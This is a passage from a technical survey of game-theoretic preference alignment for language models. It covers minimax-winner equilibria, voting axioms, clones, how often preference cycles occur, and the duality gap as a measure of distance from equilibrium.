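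Munos and colleagues use their three types of judge to argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Type 1 makes up a share 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. The margin in each pair is simply the share of the type that cares about it, because the other judges split evenly. The equilibrium probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are then

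(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

Summing each response's margins gives 3ε/2 for y₁, −3ε/2 for y₂ and zero for y₃. The highest reward goes to y₁ if ε is slightly positive and to y₂ if it is slightly negative, and a policy that simply maximises the reward always gives that response. The equilibrium changes only slightly, from about 34%, 34% and 32% at ε = 0.01 to about 33%, 33% and 34% at ε = −0.01.

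The penalty removes the jump because the scores are tiny near ε = 0. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, a policy that starts from a uniform reference gives each response between 33% and 34%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this smoothing pulls the policy towards the pretrained model, which is not guaranteed to reflect anyone's preferences. The result here is good only because the reference policy was already close to the equilibrium.

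The equilibrium can also jump. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues consider three models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2, and Model 2 to Model 3, by a margin of 0.6. English-language users also prefer Model 1 to Model 3 by 0.6, while Spanish-language users prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same amount. If 49% of users are in the English group, there is a cycle, and the equilibrium gives Models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each. At 51%, Model 1 is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. In general, the equilibrium changes continuously while it is unique and can jump at points where there is more than one equilibrium, such as ties. The example with three types of judge stays away from such points when ε is small, so it is a favorable case for the equilibrium's stability.

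### Whether the equilibrium preserves diversity

Several papers recommend the equilibrium because it respects diverse preferences. Swamy and colleagues imagine a population split evenly between two options. A reward model fitted to a finite sample will probably score one option slightly higher, and the trained policy will then choose it almost every time, leaving half the population unsatisfied.

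With two options, the equilibrium is majority rule, even at 51 to 49, so it doesn't solve this problem. If 100 judges answer a question on which the population is evenly split, their votes tie only about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of samples, the equilibrium of the recorded votes puts all its probability on one option, as the reward maximiser would.

Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "diverse". Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call preferences diverse when no single response beats all the others. The equilibrium preserves diversity in that sense, because without such a response (a Condorcet winner) it has to mix several responses, leaving exact ties aside. But a population that splits 51 to 49 on every question is diverse in the ordinary sense, and the equilibrium gives no probability to the responses its minority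 prefers. How much the equilibrium mixes in practice therefore depends on how often majority preferences form cycles.

Khalaf and colleagues find the same concentration in votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The equilibrium over the models in their data puts 100% of the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model does noticeably worse in some languages than it does on average. When they instead maximise the worst result across four language groups, the probability spreads over four models, with 36.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

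Random dictatorship does represent minorities. It draws one judge at random and returns that judge's favourite, so if judges split 51 to 49 between two answers, it returns the answers in those proportions. With the 100 judges, it returns A 25% of the time, B 35% and C 40%. But it doesn't have the equilibrium's guarantee, because a rival that always answers C beats this mixture by about 53 to 47.

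### The axioms that single it out

Voting theorists usually judge a rule by axioms, which are general requirements on how its outcome should depend on the votes. Brandl and colleagues prove that choosing the minimax winner is the only rule for setting probabilities that satisfies Condorcet consistency, population consistency and invariance to clones. They also require the rule to meet some technical conditions, such as being continuous and almost always returning a single mixture.

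Condorcet consistency requires a rule to choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the example of the five people, the rule must choose blue. Borda fails this requirement, and so does random dictatorship, which would still answer red 40% of the time.

Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of judges would each choose the same mixture, the combined group can also choose it. The equilibrium satisfies this because the combined group's payoffs are weighted averages of the two groups' payoffs, so a mixture that no opponent beats in either group is also unbeaten in the combined group. Swamy and colleagues consider this property especially useful for developers who reuse preference datasets.

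The Simpson–Kramer rule fails this test. It picks C for the original 100 judges. Suppose a second group has 40 judges, of whom 21 rank the responses C, B, A and 19 rank them B, C, A. C beats both others in this group, so the rule picks C again. But among all 140 judges, B beats A by 75 to 65 and C by 79 to 61. B is then a Condorcet winner, so the rule picks B for the combined group even though it picked C for each group separately. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1978 proof by Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick that every Condorcet-consistent rule that doesn't use probabilities has this problem. The equilibrium avoids it because it didn't choose C outright for the first group, so the two groups had no common choice to preserve.

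A voting rule is invariant to clones if adding a clone of one response leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. Two responses are exact clones if every judge ranks them next to each other, so that both have the same record against everything else. If a developer adds three more copies of C to the original list, the equilibrium still gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.5, and the four copies of C share the remaining 0.3. A reward model fitted to comparisons among all six responses would put B first instead of C, because this pool is the same as the one in which four of every six responses are C.

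Clones can distort the Simpson–Kramer rule's choice in another way. Suppose C comes in three wordings, and the judges' preferences among them form a cycle in which each wording loses to another by 66 to 34 or 67 to 33. B's worst defeat is 65 to 35, against A. Every wording of C now has a worse defeat than that, so the rule picks B instead of C. The equilibrium again gives the three wordings a total probability of 0.3.

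Brandl and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem, in which one stronger axiom replaces both Condorcet consistency and clone invariance. Under this axiom, the rule must divide the clones' share in the same proportions as it would divide the probability if the clones were the only options. For example, if 55 of the 100 judges prefer one wording of C to the other, that wording gets the whole 0.3. Brandl and colleagues also show that, under their technical conditions, no rule without probabilities can satisfy both population consistency and clone invariance. Random dictatorship satisfies both and fails only Condorcet consistency, so these two axioms lead to the equilibrium only if one also accepts that an option preferred by a bare majority should get all the probability.

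### Near-clones

A language model often produces many paraphrases of a few answers. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer can find and merge exact copies, but that near-copies are harder to handle. The clone axiom doesn't cover near-copies, and a small difference between responses can change the equilibrium a lot.

For example, suppose 51 of 100 judges prefer response E to response F. The equilibrium puts all its probability on E. A developer then adds E', a reworded version of E. Forty-nine judges rank both versions above F, 49 rank both below it, and the remaining two rank E first, F second and E' last. Seventy-five of the 100 prefer E' to E. E still beats F by 51 to 49, but F beats E' by the same margin, so the three responses form a cycle. The equilibrium now gives F a probability of 92.6% and each version of E 3.7%. If those two judges had also ranked both versions above F, E'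 would have been a Condorcet winner and F would have had zero probability.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters one would have to remove to make them exact clones. That share is 2% for E and E'. He studies three voting rules that are immune to exact clones (instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule) and shows that with four or more candidates none of them is immune to near-clones, however small the share is. His data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating judges are more reassuring, because the closer two candidates are to being exact clones, the less often removing one changes the result. He doesn't test the equilibrium, but the example of E and E' shows that it has the same weakness in principle.

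Khalaf and colleagues prove that, if the equilibrium is unique, adding near-clones that do no better than the original response against any opponent leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. They prove this for their worst-case version of the equilibrium, which includes the ordinary one as a special case. The result does not cover E', because E' beats E itself. A clumsier paraphrase is therefore safe to add, but one that most judges prefer to the original may not be if it loses a few votes against a close rival.

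### Changing the payoff

The preference game could use some other function of the preference probability as its payoff. Shi and colleagues write the payoff as Ψ(P(y over y')) and work out which functions Ψ preserve which properties, assuming that no two responses tie exactly. The results are:

- The equilibrium strategy is always the Condorcet winner, when there is one, exactly if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.
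- If that holds and Ψ has no jump at 1/2, the equilibrium mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner exactly if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.
- If Ψ has no jump at 1/2, the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set exactly if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. When the list includes the widely disliked response D, the Smith set contains A, B and C. The equality in the last condition means that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the payoff, apart from a constant, as it does for M.

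Many functions satisfy that condition. One is the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)). When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a comparison are the difference between the two scores, so the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. When preferences don't follow it, the game still has an equilibrium inside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues therefore present the log-odds game as a natural extension of standard RLHF. They also show that counting only who wins each majority contest works, although that payoff jumps at 1/2. For the 100 judges, the choice of payoff makes a large difference to the mixture:

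| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of each majority contest only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plain margin, M | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Margin cubed | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

All four payoffs satisfy Condorcet consistency and are invariant to exact clones, because responses with the same record still have the same record after the transformation. Population consistency favours the plain margin, because merging two groups of judges averages their preference probabilities, and therefore their margins, but not their log-odds or the cubes of their margins. So if two groups have the same log-odds equilibrium, merging them can produce a slightly different one. Brandl and colleagues note that with cubed margins this can happen only with at least four responses.

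Shi and colleagues also use these conditions to judge imperfect preference models, by treating a model's estimate as a transformed version of the true probability. A model that turns every 55% majority into 90% still leads to the Condorcet winner, because it preserves which response the majority prefers in each pair. A greater concern is that several preference models in use don't guarantee that their estimates for the two orders of the same pair sum to one. When they don't, the equilibrium may include responses from outside the Smith set.

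Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth transformation Ψ that could be learned in practice guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a chosen target policy, such as one that gives answers in the same proportions as the judges' votes. This holds even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who wants a 51 to 49 split among judges to produce the same split among answers therefore needs a different objective.

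## How often no single response beats all the others

If a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the minimax winner gives that response every time, and a developer could find that response by majority voting without solving a game. Mixing responses matters only for the remaining prompts. Their number depends on the judges, the number of responses and how different the responses are.

### What a cycle rules out

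Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no two responses tie exactly, a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. To represent them, the reward must score y above y' whenever a majority prefers y, but it need not predict the size of the majority.

The example of A, B and C showed that no reward can represent a cycle of preferences. Conversely, if there are no cycles, a reward exists. If every response lost to some other, we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would complete a cycle. So without cycles, some response beats all the others. We can rank it first, remove it and repeat with the rest, then assign scores in the resulting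 order. A Bradley–Terry fit can still fail to recover this order, as it did with the five people and three colours.

A prompt without a Condorcet winner therefore always has a cycle, but a prompt with a cycle may still have a Condorcet winner. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%. The equilibrium is the fourth response. The share of prompts with a cycle is thus an upper limit on the share where the equilibrium has to mix responses.

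More generally, Liu and colleagues show that responses fall into ordered groups. Each group is either a single response or a set linked by a cycle, and every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. The top group is called the Smith set. The equilibrium doesn't always use all of it. In another of their examples, the Smith set has four responses, and the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

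### Many responses and few judges

In the main theorem, the number of judges, m, is fixed and the number of responses, n, grows. Each judge ranks all the responses independently under the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The judge draws a first choice with probability proportional to weight, removes it, draws a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. The weights can differ, but they must stay between two fixed positive bounds as n grows.

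Under these assumptions, with at least three judges, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. That is 1/√n for three judges, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. The chance of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast.

A rough argument for three judges shows where the rate comes from. A response y wins only if no other response ranks above it for two or more judges. If each judge puts y at about position k, any two judges will agree on about k²/n responses that belong above it, so y has a good chance only if k is at most about √n. The probability that all three judges place y that high is about (1/√n)³ = n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that there is one is about n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

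With three judges and equal weights, a Condorcet winner exists about 94% of the time for three responses, two thirds of the time for ten, 26% for 100 and 9% for 1,000. Liu and colleagues also simulated cases where one response has a larger weight than the rest, and its chance of being the Condorcet winner fell at the predicted rate. The limit still holds if a minority of the judges have arbitrary rankings, such as one judge in five or four in eleven.

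A strong favourite can delay the decline until there are many responses. Suppose one response has weight 99 and all its rivals have weight 1, so that each judge prefers it to any given rival with probability 99%. It is the Condorcet winner for more than 99% of three-judge panels when it has 20 rivals, but for less than 1% when it has a million.

A more serious problem with applying the theorem to the preference game is that its cycles appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population of judges. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ denotes the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log λ. If the weights differ, the population as a whole has no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner. With a fixed list of responses, the cycles therefore disappear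 as the panel grows. They represent real disagreement only if the panel is itself the group the model should serve.

The theorem shows that a game with a few judges and a long list of responses will probably have a mixed equilibrium. It doesn't show that the mixture protects a minority in the wider population, although Liu and colleagues interpret the mixture that way.

### Near-duplicates

The Luce model also treats every response as a separate competitor, even when two responses give the same answer in different words. A language model that answers a prompt 1,000 times may give ten different answers, each worded 100 ways. Judges will tend to rank wordings of the same answer close together, so the effective n for contests between answers is closer to ten than 1,000. With three judges and equal weights, the chance that one answer beats all the others is about two thirds when n is ten, compared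 with 9% when n is 1,000.

Different wordings of the same answer, by contrast, can easily form a cycle. Judges have little reason to prefer one wording to another, so the comparisons are close and a finite panel may not rank them consistently. A prompt may then have an answer that beats all the others but no single response that does, and the equilibrium mixes only over wordings of that answer. A count of mixed equilibria is therefore not very informative unless paraphrases are merged first.

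### Cycles that come from noise

The way votes are collected affects how often false cycles appear. Suppose the population is evenly split on every pair among three responses. If the same judges rank all three, a cycle appears in about 6% of three-judge panels and 9% of very large ones. If a different panel with an odd number of judges votes on each pair, the three results are independent coin tosses. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

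Noise can also make a real order look like a cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The recorded majorities form a cycle 20% of the time with 11 separate judges for each pair, and less than 0.1% of the time with 501.

Fitting a reward reduces this noise because each score draws on every comparison that involves the response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares the two approaches when a true scalar reward exists. With 20 responses and 100 judgements per pair, its formulas show with 95% confidence that the largest error in any preference probability is at most 0.21 when each pair is estimated alone and at most 0.08 when a reward is fitted. The gap between these upper bounds grows roughly as the square root of the number of responses. However, fitting a reward removes real cycles along with false ones.

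A trained preference model makes errors that repeated queries won't average away. Formenti and colleagues found that the average prediction of five such models disagreed with a language-model judge on 24.3% of held-out pairs. Suppose three responses have a true order, and a model reverses each pair independently with probability e. Its predictions then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is about 18% when e is 24.3%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this figure only indicates the rough scale.

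The order in which a judge sees two responses can create a cycle that doesn't reflect real preferences. If a judge picks whichever response comes first when two are close, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. Formenti and colleagues guarded against this by having their language-model judge compare each newly generated pair 11 times, in random order each time. Without a check like this, a measured rate of cycles is hard to interpret.

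### Measured rates

The most relevant data from human judges compare whole models. LMArena's users write their own prompts, so one can pool their votes by model but not by response. Khalaf and colleagues found that the equilibrium put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means no other model beat it in the pooled votes, though there may still be cycles among lower-ranked models.

Pooling also hides much disagreement. For the five most disputed pairs of models, Khalaf and colleagues estimate that two language groups drawn at random, weighted by size, prefer opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. Such reversals can produce cycles, but they don't show that any cycle occurs. Measuring how often cycles occur among responses would require several people to compare every pair in a set of answers to the same prompt. One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, and with only one vote on each pair,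 a real cycle can't be distinguished from chance.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by Xu and others as evidence that cycles occur when language models act as judges, but gives no rate. A small comparison by Formenti and colleagues found no cycle between whole policies. Their language-model judge compared three trained policies on 500 prompts, judging each pair of responses 11 times. Two of the policies each beat the third with about 55% of the judgements, and one of those two beat the other with 50.7%.

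The clearest rate for individual responses comes from using trained models as judges. Pásztor and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each quality and gave each model one vote. For every validation prompt, they collected 20 responses, five from each of four language models, and recorded the majority choice for all 190 pairs. They found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts.

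| Cycles among the 20 responses | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| none | about 43% |
| 1 to 9 | 33.3% |
| 10 to 99 | 17.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 2.5% |

These preferences are much more orderly than random rankings. If five judges ranked 20 responses at random, they would produce an average of about 79 three-way cycles per prompt, and almost every prompt would have at least one. In the 33.3% of prompts with one to nine cycles, no cyclic group can contain more than five responses, because a group of six has at least ten cycles.

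The 57% comes from conflict between the five criteria rather than sampling noise or an order effect, since each reward model on its own ranks the responses consistently. It is much less certain that the figure reflects human disagreement. The models for correctness, helpfulness and coherence matched the human ratings on only 59% to 61% of validation pairs, not far above chance. The setup also makes conflict more likely, because it counts shorter and simpler responses as better on two of the five criteria. In addition, one of the four language models mostly repeated a stock refusal, and identical responses could appear to beat each other because the voting formula counts equal scores as a win for both sides.

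Pásztor and colleagues used the same preference model to compare five policies, including the starting model, and found no cycles. The policies could be ranked consistently from best to worst. Averaging over prompts can evidently remove cycles that exist on many individual prompts, so a clear winner on a leaderboard is weak evidence that one response beats all the others on a given prompt.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

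Counting cycles ignores the size of the majorities. Another method measures how much of the preference table a ranking leaves unexplained. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from the log-odds of each comparison. They use an earlier result from game theory, that any table of such log-odds splits uniquely into a transitive part, the difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for every response.

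For the 100 judges, each response's rating is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself. The ratings are 0.23 for C, −0.07 for B and −0.16 for A, the same order as the Borda count. Subtracting the rating differences from the pairwise log-odds leaves 0.708 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A. These remainders add up to 2.123, the sum that no set of scores could cancel. The cyclic part accounts for 86% of the table's total squared log-odds.

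A cyclic part doesn't imply a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 73 to 27, so the log-odds for each pair are about 1. The ratings predict log-odds of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, which leaves a remainder of 0.33 on each pair even though A is a Condorcet winner.

Huang and colleagues build a preference model with the same two parts. For each response it computes a score and a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors supply the cyclic part. They compare it with the General Preference Model, which uses only vectors. In the simplest version of that model, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response less than half a turn behind it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, and no fourth point can beat all three. Vectors with more numbers allow a response to beat a whole cycle, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed vector length, there is some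 cycle that no response can beat. Adding a separate score solves this, because a response with a high enough score beats every member of the cycle.

On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, they report gains over both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model, such as 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it. They emphasize the results on questions with several equally good answers. Handling ties well is useful, but it isn't evidence of cycles, and we can't tell from a modest gain in accuracy how many prompts lack a Condorcet winner.

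### Cycles among the best responses

The equilibrium mixes responses only if the cycle is in the top group. Pásztor and colleagues count cycles anywhere among the 20 responses and don't report how many prompts had a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium could be a true mixture on anywhere from almost none of the prompts to 57% of them. If a prompt had a single three-way cycle that was equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, the chance of it being at the top would be 1 in 18.

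Cycles probably aren't spread so evenly. Responses of similar quality beat each other by narrow margins, so real differences in taste, or noise, can more easily produce a cycle among them. Training also removes the clearly bad responses, so a trained policy's samples may be closer in quality than a pool drawn from four different models. Both points suggest that cycles are more common among the best responses than the one-in-18 figure implies, though neither is a measurement.

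How much such a cycle matters depends on its margins. With five judges, the narrowest possible majority is 3 to 2, so on any prompt without a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives the same response loses to some rival by at least 60 to 40. In a large population, every majority in the cycle might be 51 to 49. A policy that always gave one of those responses would then lose to any other response in the cycle by at most 51 to 49, and the exact mixture would do very little better.

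## The duality gap: measuring distance from the equilibrium

Training rarely reaches an equilibrium exactly, and how much a near miss matters depends on the preference margins. Policies can be compared by how badly each can still lose. The standard measure is the duality gap, which is the best payoff an opponent can get against the policy minus the policy's own worst payoff.

### Definition and calculation

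For a policy π, the duality gap is

DG(π) = max over π' of M(π', π) − min over π' of M(π, π').

The first term is the payoff of the best response to π. The second is what π receives from its most damaging opponent, which is the same policy. Since M(π, π') = −M(π', π), the rival that makes the first quantity largest makes the second smallest, and the minimum is minus the maximum. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this step to bound the gap of a training method. It simplifies the definition to

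DG(π) = 2 · max over π' of M(π', π).

The two terms come from general zero-sum games, where the players have different strategies and nobody knows the value of the game in advance. In those games, the terms are upper and lower bounds on the value. The preference game has a known value of zero, and the bounds are equally far above and below it.

As with the linear program, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same response, because a mixed rival's payoff is an average of theirs. Therefore

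DG(π) = 2 · max over y of M(y, π).

With a finite list of responses and a known payoff table, the duality gap of a policy π is quick to calculate. It is twice the largest average margin that any single response achieves against the responses π gives. This calculation needs no linear program, although finding the equilibrium does.

With many prompts, the rival can pick a different response for each one, so the overall gap is the average of the gaps on individual prompts. An overall gap of 0.02 could mean a gap of 0.02 on every prompt, or a gap of 1 on 2% of prompts, where some response beats the policy 75% of the time, and no gap on the rest.

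### Why it is zero exactly at equilibrium

A rival can always copy π and get a payoff of zero. The best response does at least as well, so the gap is never negative.

If the gap is zero, no rival has a positive payoff against π, so M(π, π') ≥ 0 for every π', which is the guarantee that makes π a minimax winner. Conversely, no rival has a positive payoff against a minimax winner, and a rival that copies it gets zero, so the maximum payoff and the gap are both zero. The gap reaches its maximum of 2 when every judge prefers the same response to anything the policy gives.

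Gao and colleagues call π an ε-approximate minimax winner if DG(π) ≤ ε. No rival then has a payoff above ε/2 against π, so no rival beats π in more than a fraction 1/2 + ε/4 of comparisons. For ε = 0.04, that limit is 51%.

The duality gap of a mixture of policies is never larger than the average of their individual gaps. A rival's payoff against the mixture is the average of its payoffs against the policies in it, and one rival is rarely the best response to all of them. This helps explain why guarantees such as the regret bound of Swamy and colleagues apply to the average policy, not the last one.

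### Gaps in the example

With the 100 judges, C is the best response to the even mixture and has an average payoff of 0.1 against it, so the mixture has a gap of 0.2. The table gives the same calculation for other policies, including those that standard RLHF produces from a uniform reference policy.

| Policy | Best response | Its win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 75% | 1.0 |
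| Always B | A | 65% | 0.6 |
| Always C | B | 60% | 0.4 |
| Standard RLHF, τ = 0.1 | B | 58.6% | 0.34 |
| Even mixture | C | 55% | 0.2 |
| Standard RLHF, τ = 1 | C | 54.1% | 0.16 |
| Random dictatorship | C | 52.8% | 0.11 |
| Equilibrium (A 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.3) | A, B and C all tie | 50% | 0 |

The win rate in each row is 1/2 plus a quarter of the gap. "Always A", "always B" and "always C" have an average gap of 0.67, but an even mixture of them has a gap of only 0.2. Standard RLHF with a strong penalty (τ = 1) starts from the uniform policy and reduces the gap slightly. With a weaker penalty, the policy follows the fitted reward more closely and the gap rises towards 0.4, the gap for "always C".

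Published gaps are often half as large as these. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses the preference probability P as the payoff. This gives the same gap as the scale of Chen and colleagues, because the constant of one half cancels in the subtraction. On both scales, the even mixture has a gap of 0.1. A gap of 0.1 means that some rival wins 55% of comparisons if the payoff is P, but only 52.5% if it is M. Similarly, a policy that Chen and colleagues call a δ-NE (a Nash equilibrium to within δ) is a 2δ-approximate minimax winner.

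### What a small gap leaves open

The gap measures how much a policy can lose, not how far its probabilities are from the equilibrium's. If 51 of 100 judges prefer response E to response F, the equilibrium always answers E. A policy that always answers F never gives the equilibrium's answer, but its gap is only 0.04 because the best rival beats it just 51% of the time.

The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the example with 100 judges, "always B" shares half of its probability with the equilibrium and "always C" shares 30%. "Always B" is therefore closer by that measure, but it has the larger gap, 0.6 compared with 0.4 for "always C". So a policy can move towards the equilibrium during training while its gap increases.

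Chen and colleagues saw the gap fluctuate in their simulations and concluded that one should also analyse the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the equilibrium and the policy. A small divergence from an equilibrium π* to the policy π guarantees a small gap, because the square of the gap on their scale is at most 2 · KL(π* ‖ π).

Whether a small gap means that a policy is close to equilibrium depends on the payoff table. For each table, Chen and colleagues divide the largest absolute payoff of any response against a policy by the policy's distance from equilibrium, and define a constant as the smallest possible value of this ratio. They prove that the constant is positive if some equilibrium uses every response, but it can be tiny. In a three-way cycle of 51 to 49 majorities, the equilibrium is the even mixture. A policy that always gives the same response is far from it, yet its gap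 is only 0.04. Dividing every margin by ten would divide that gap by ten and leave the equilibrium unchanged.

A policy with a smaller gap doesn't necessarily win a direct comparison either. "Always C" has a smaller gap than "always B" but loses to it 60 to 40. The gap depends only on how a policy does against the opponent that beats it most often, which for C is B. It doesn't measure how often a policy wins against weak opponents.

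A gap of zero also doesn't mean that the responses are good. If most judges prefer a confident wrong answer to every other response, including a hesitant correct one, a policy that always gives that wrong answer has a gap of zero. The gap is calculated from the judges' preferences, so it can't reveal a fault in those preferences.

### Why it is hard to measure for a language model

We can easily estimate one rival's payoff by drawing responses from the rival and from π, asking judges to compare them, and averaging the results. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.03 for the payoff and 0.06 for twice the payoff.

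Finding the best rival is much harder, because the maximum runs over every string the model could produce. A search can examine only a minute fraction of them. Any rival that it does find gives a lower bound: if a rival wins a share w of the comparisons, then

DG(π) ≥ 4w − 2.

If a rival wins 58% of the time, the gap is at least 0.32. If every rival tested loses, the gap could still be large, because a stronger rival may exist.

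One way to search is to train an opponent. With π held fixed, M(y, π) is a number for each response y, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it as a reward and look for a policy that maximises it. This can take as much compute as training π did, and every new version of π needs a new opponent. If the judge is itself a model, the opponent may also learn to win with text that exploits the judge's mistakes. Its win rate still gives a lower bound on the gap under that judge's preferences, but human judges might not prefer its responses.

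Comparing π with a fixed pool of responses or models takes less compute, but the bound can be too low if the pool lacks strong rivals. In the example, "always C" beats A and D and ties with itself, so a pool of A, C and D gives a bound of 0. Adding B raises the bound to the true value of 0.4. If the pool consists of models, one can make a stronger rival by choosing, for each prompt, the model with the highest win rate against π. The choice and the final measurement should use separate comparisons, because the highest of many noisy win rates tends to overestimate that model's true win rate.

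This problem arises in Hosseini and colleagues' method, which does not change the model's parameters. For each prompt, they draw N responses from a base model, estimate the preference probabilities between them, and use a linear program to compute the equilibrium of the game restricted to those responses. According to the estimates, no response in the sample can beat this equilibrium, but a response outside the sample might. With N = 64, the largest sample in their main comparison, a response that the base model gives 1% of the time has a 53% chance of being missing from the sample.

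They do prove an upper bound on the gap that includes rivals outside the sample. The bound grows in proportion to universal coverage, which for a given prompt is one divided by the base model's probability of its rarest response. The proof also requires a sample several times larger than universal coverage. This may be acceptable for a short list of plausible responses. But if a model can give 10^500 different responses, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^(−500), so the bound is useless unless one first excludes almost all of them.

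Gao and colleagues need a similar condition for their bound because an equilibrium policy has to hold up against every alternative, so the training data must cover every alternative's responses. If the goal were only to show that a policy earns nearly as much reward as one particular alternative, the data would need to cover only that alternative's responses. They cite earlier proofs, for multi-step games, that covering a single policy is not enough.

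### How papers report it

Researchers can compute the gap exactly in small artificial games. Chen and colleagues did so in random games with 10 responses, where the policy was a list of probabilities, and in random games with 100 responses, where it was a neural network. They could plot the gap after every update and see which methods stopped improving. They didn't repeat the test on a language model because they lacked the computing resources.

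*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) plots the gap for a game with three responses, in which b beats a by 90 to 10, c beats b by 90 to 10, and a beats c by 80 to 20. The rule for three-way cycles gives equilibrium probabilities of 4/11 for a, 3/11 for b and 4/11 for c. The even mixture is already fairly hard to exploit, with a gap of 0.13 on the M scale, while a policy that always gives the same response has a gap of 1.2 or 1.6, depending on the response. The gap of the paper's method, also called COMAL, falls almost to zero.

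For language models they report win rates between trained models instead. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it in several ways, including DPO, COMAL and two other methods that work in repeated rounds, iterative IPO and INPO. An equal mixture of two reward models acted as the judge, both in training and in the final comparison. The formula 4w − 2 turns their win rates into lower bounds on the gap under this judge's preferences:

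| Model | Strongest rival in the pool | Rival's win rate | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | iterative IPO | 94.2% | 1.77 |
| DPO | iterative IPO and COMAL, equally | 78.6% | 1.15 |
| INPO | COMAL | 64.2% | 0.57 |
| Iterative IPO | COMAL | 60.2% | 0.41 |
| COMAL | none | – | 0 |

Without COMAL, iterative IPO would have beaten every other model in the pool, and its lower bound would have been zero instead of 0.41. COMAL's bound of zero is just as provisional, because someone could add a model that beats it. Any model that beats all the others in its pool gets a bound of zero, however far it is from equilibrium. The high bounds are more informative. The DPO model's gap is at least 1.15 under this judge, apart from sampling error, because another model in the pool beats it nearly four times out of five.

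A win rate against one fixed answer is even weaker evidence. Hosseini and colleagues prove bounds on the gap, but their experiments compare each response with a reference answer from the dataset, using a language model as the judge. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, the base model wins 23.9% of these comparisons, counting draws as half. The reference answers win the other 76.1%, so the base model's gap is at least 1.04 under this judge. With their linear-program method, the win rate rises to 48.8%, and the lower bound falls to about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 prompts. Once a policy beats the reference answers, as it does on their summarisation data, a further rise in its win rate gives no information about the gap.

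### Gaps in different games

Papers also use the name "duality gap" for distances from different equilibria. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, who train image generators, define it in a game that penalises both players for leaving the reference policy μ. With M as the payoff, the first player in this game receives

J(π, π') = M(π, π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ).

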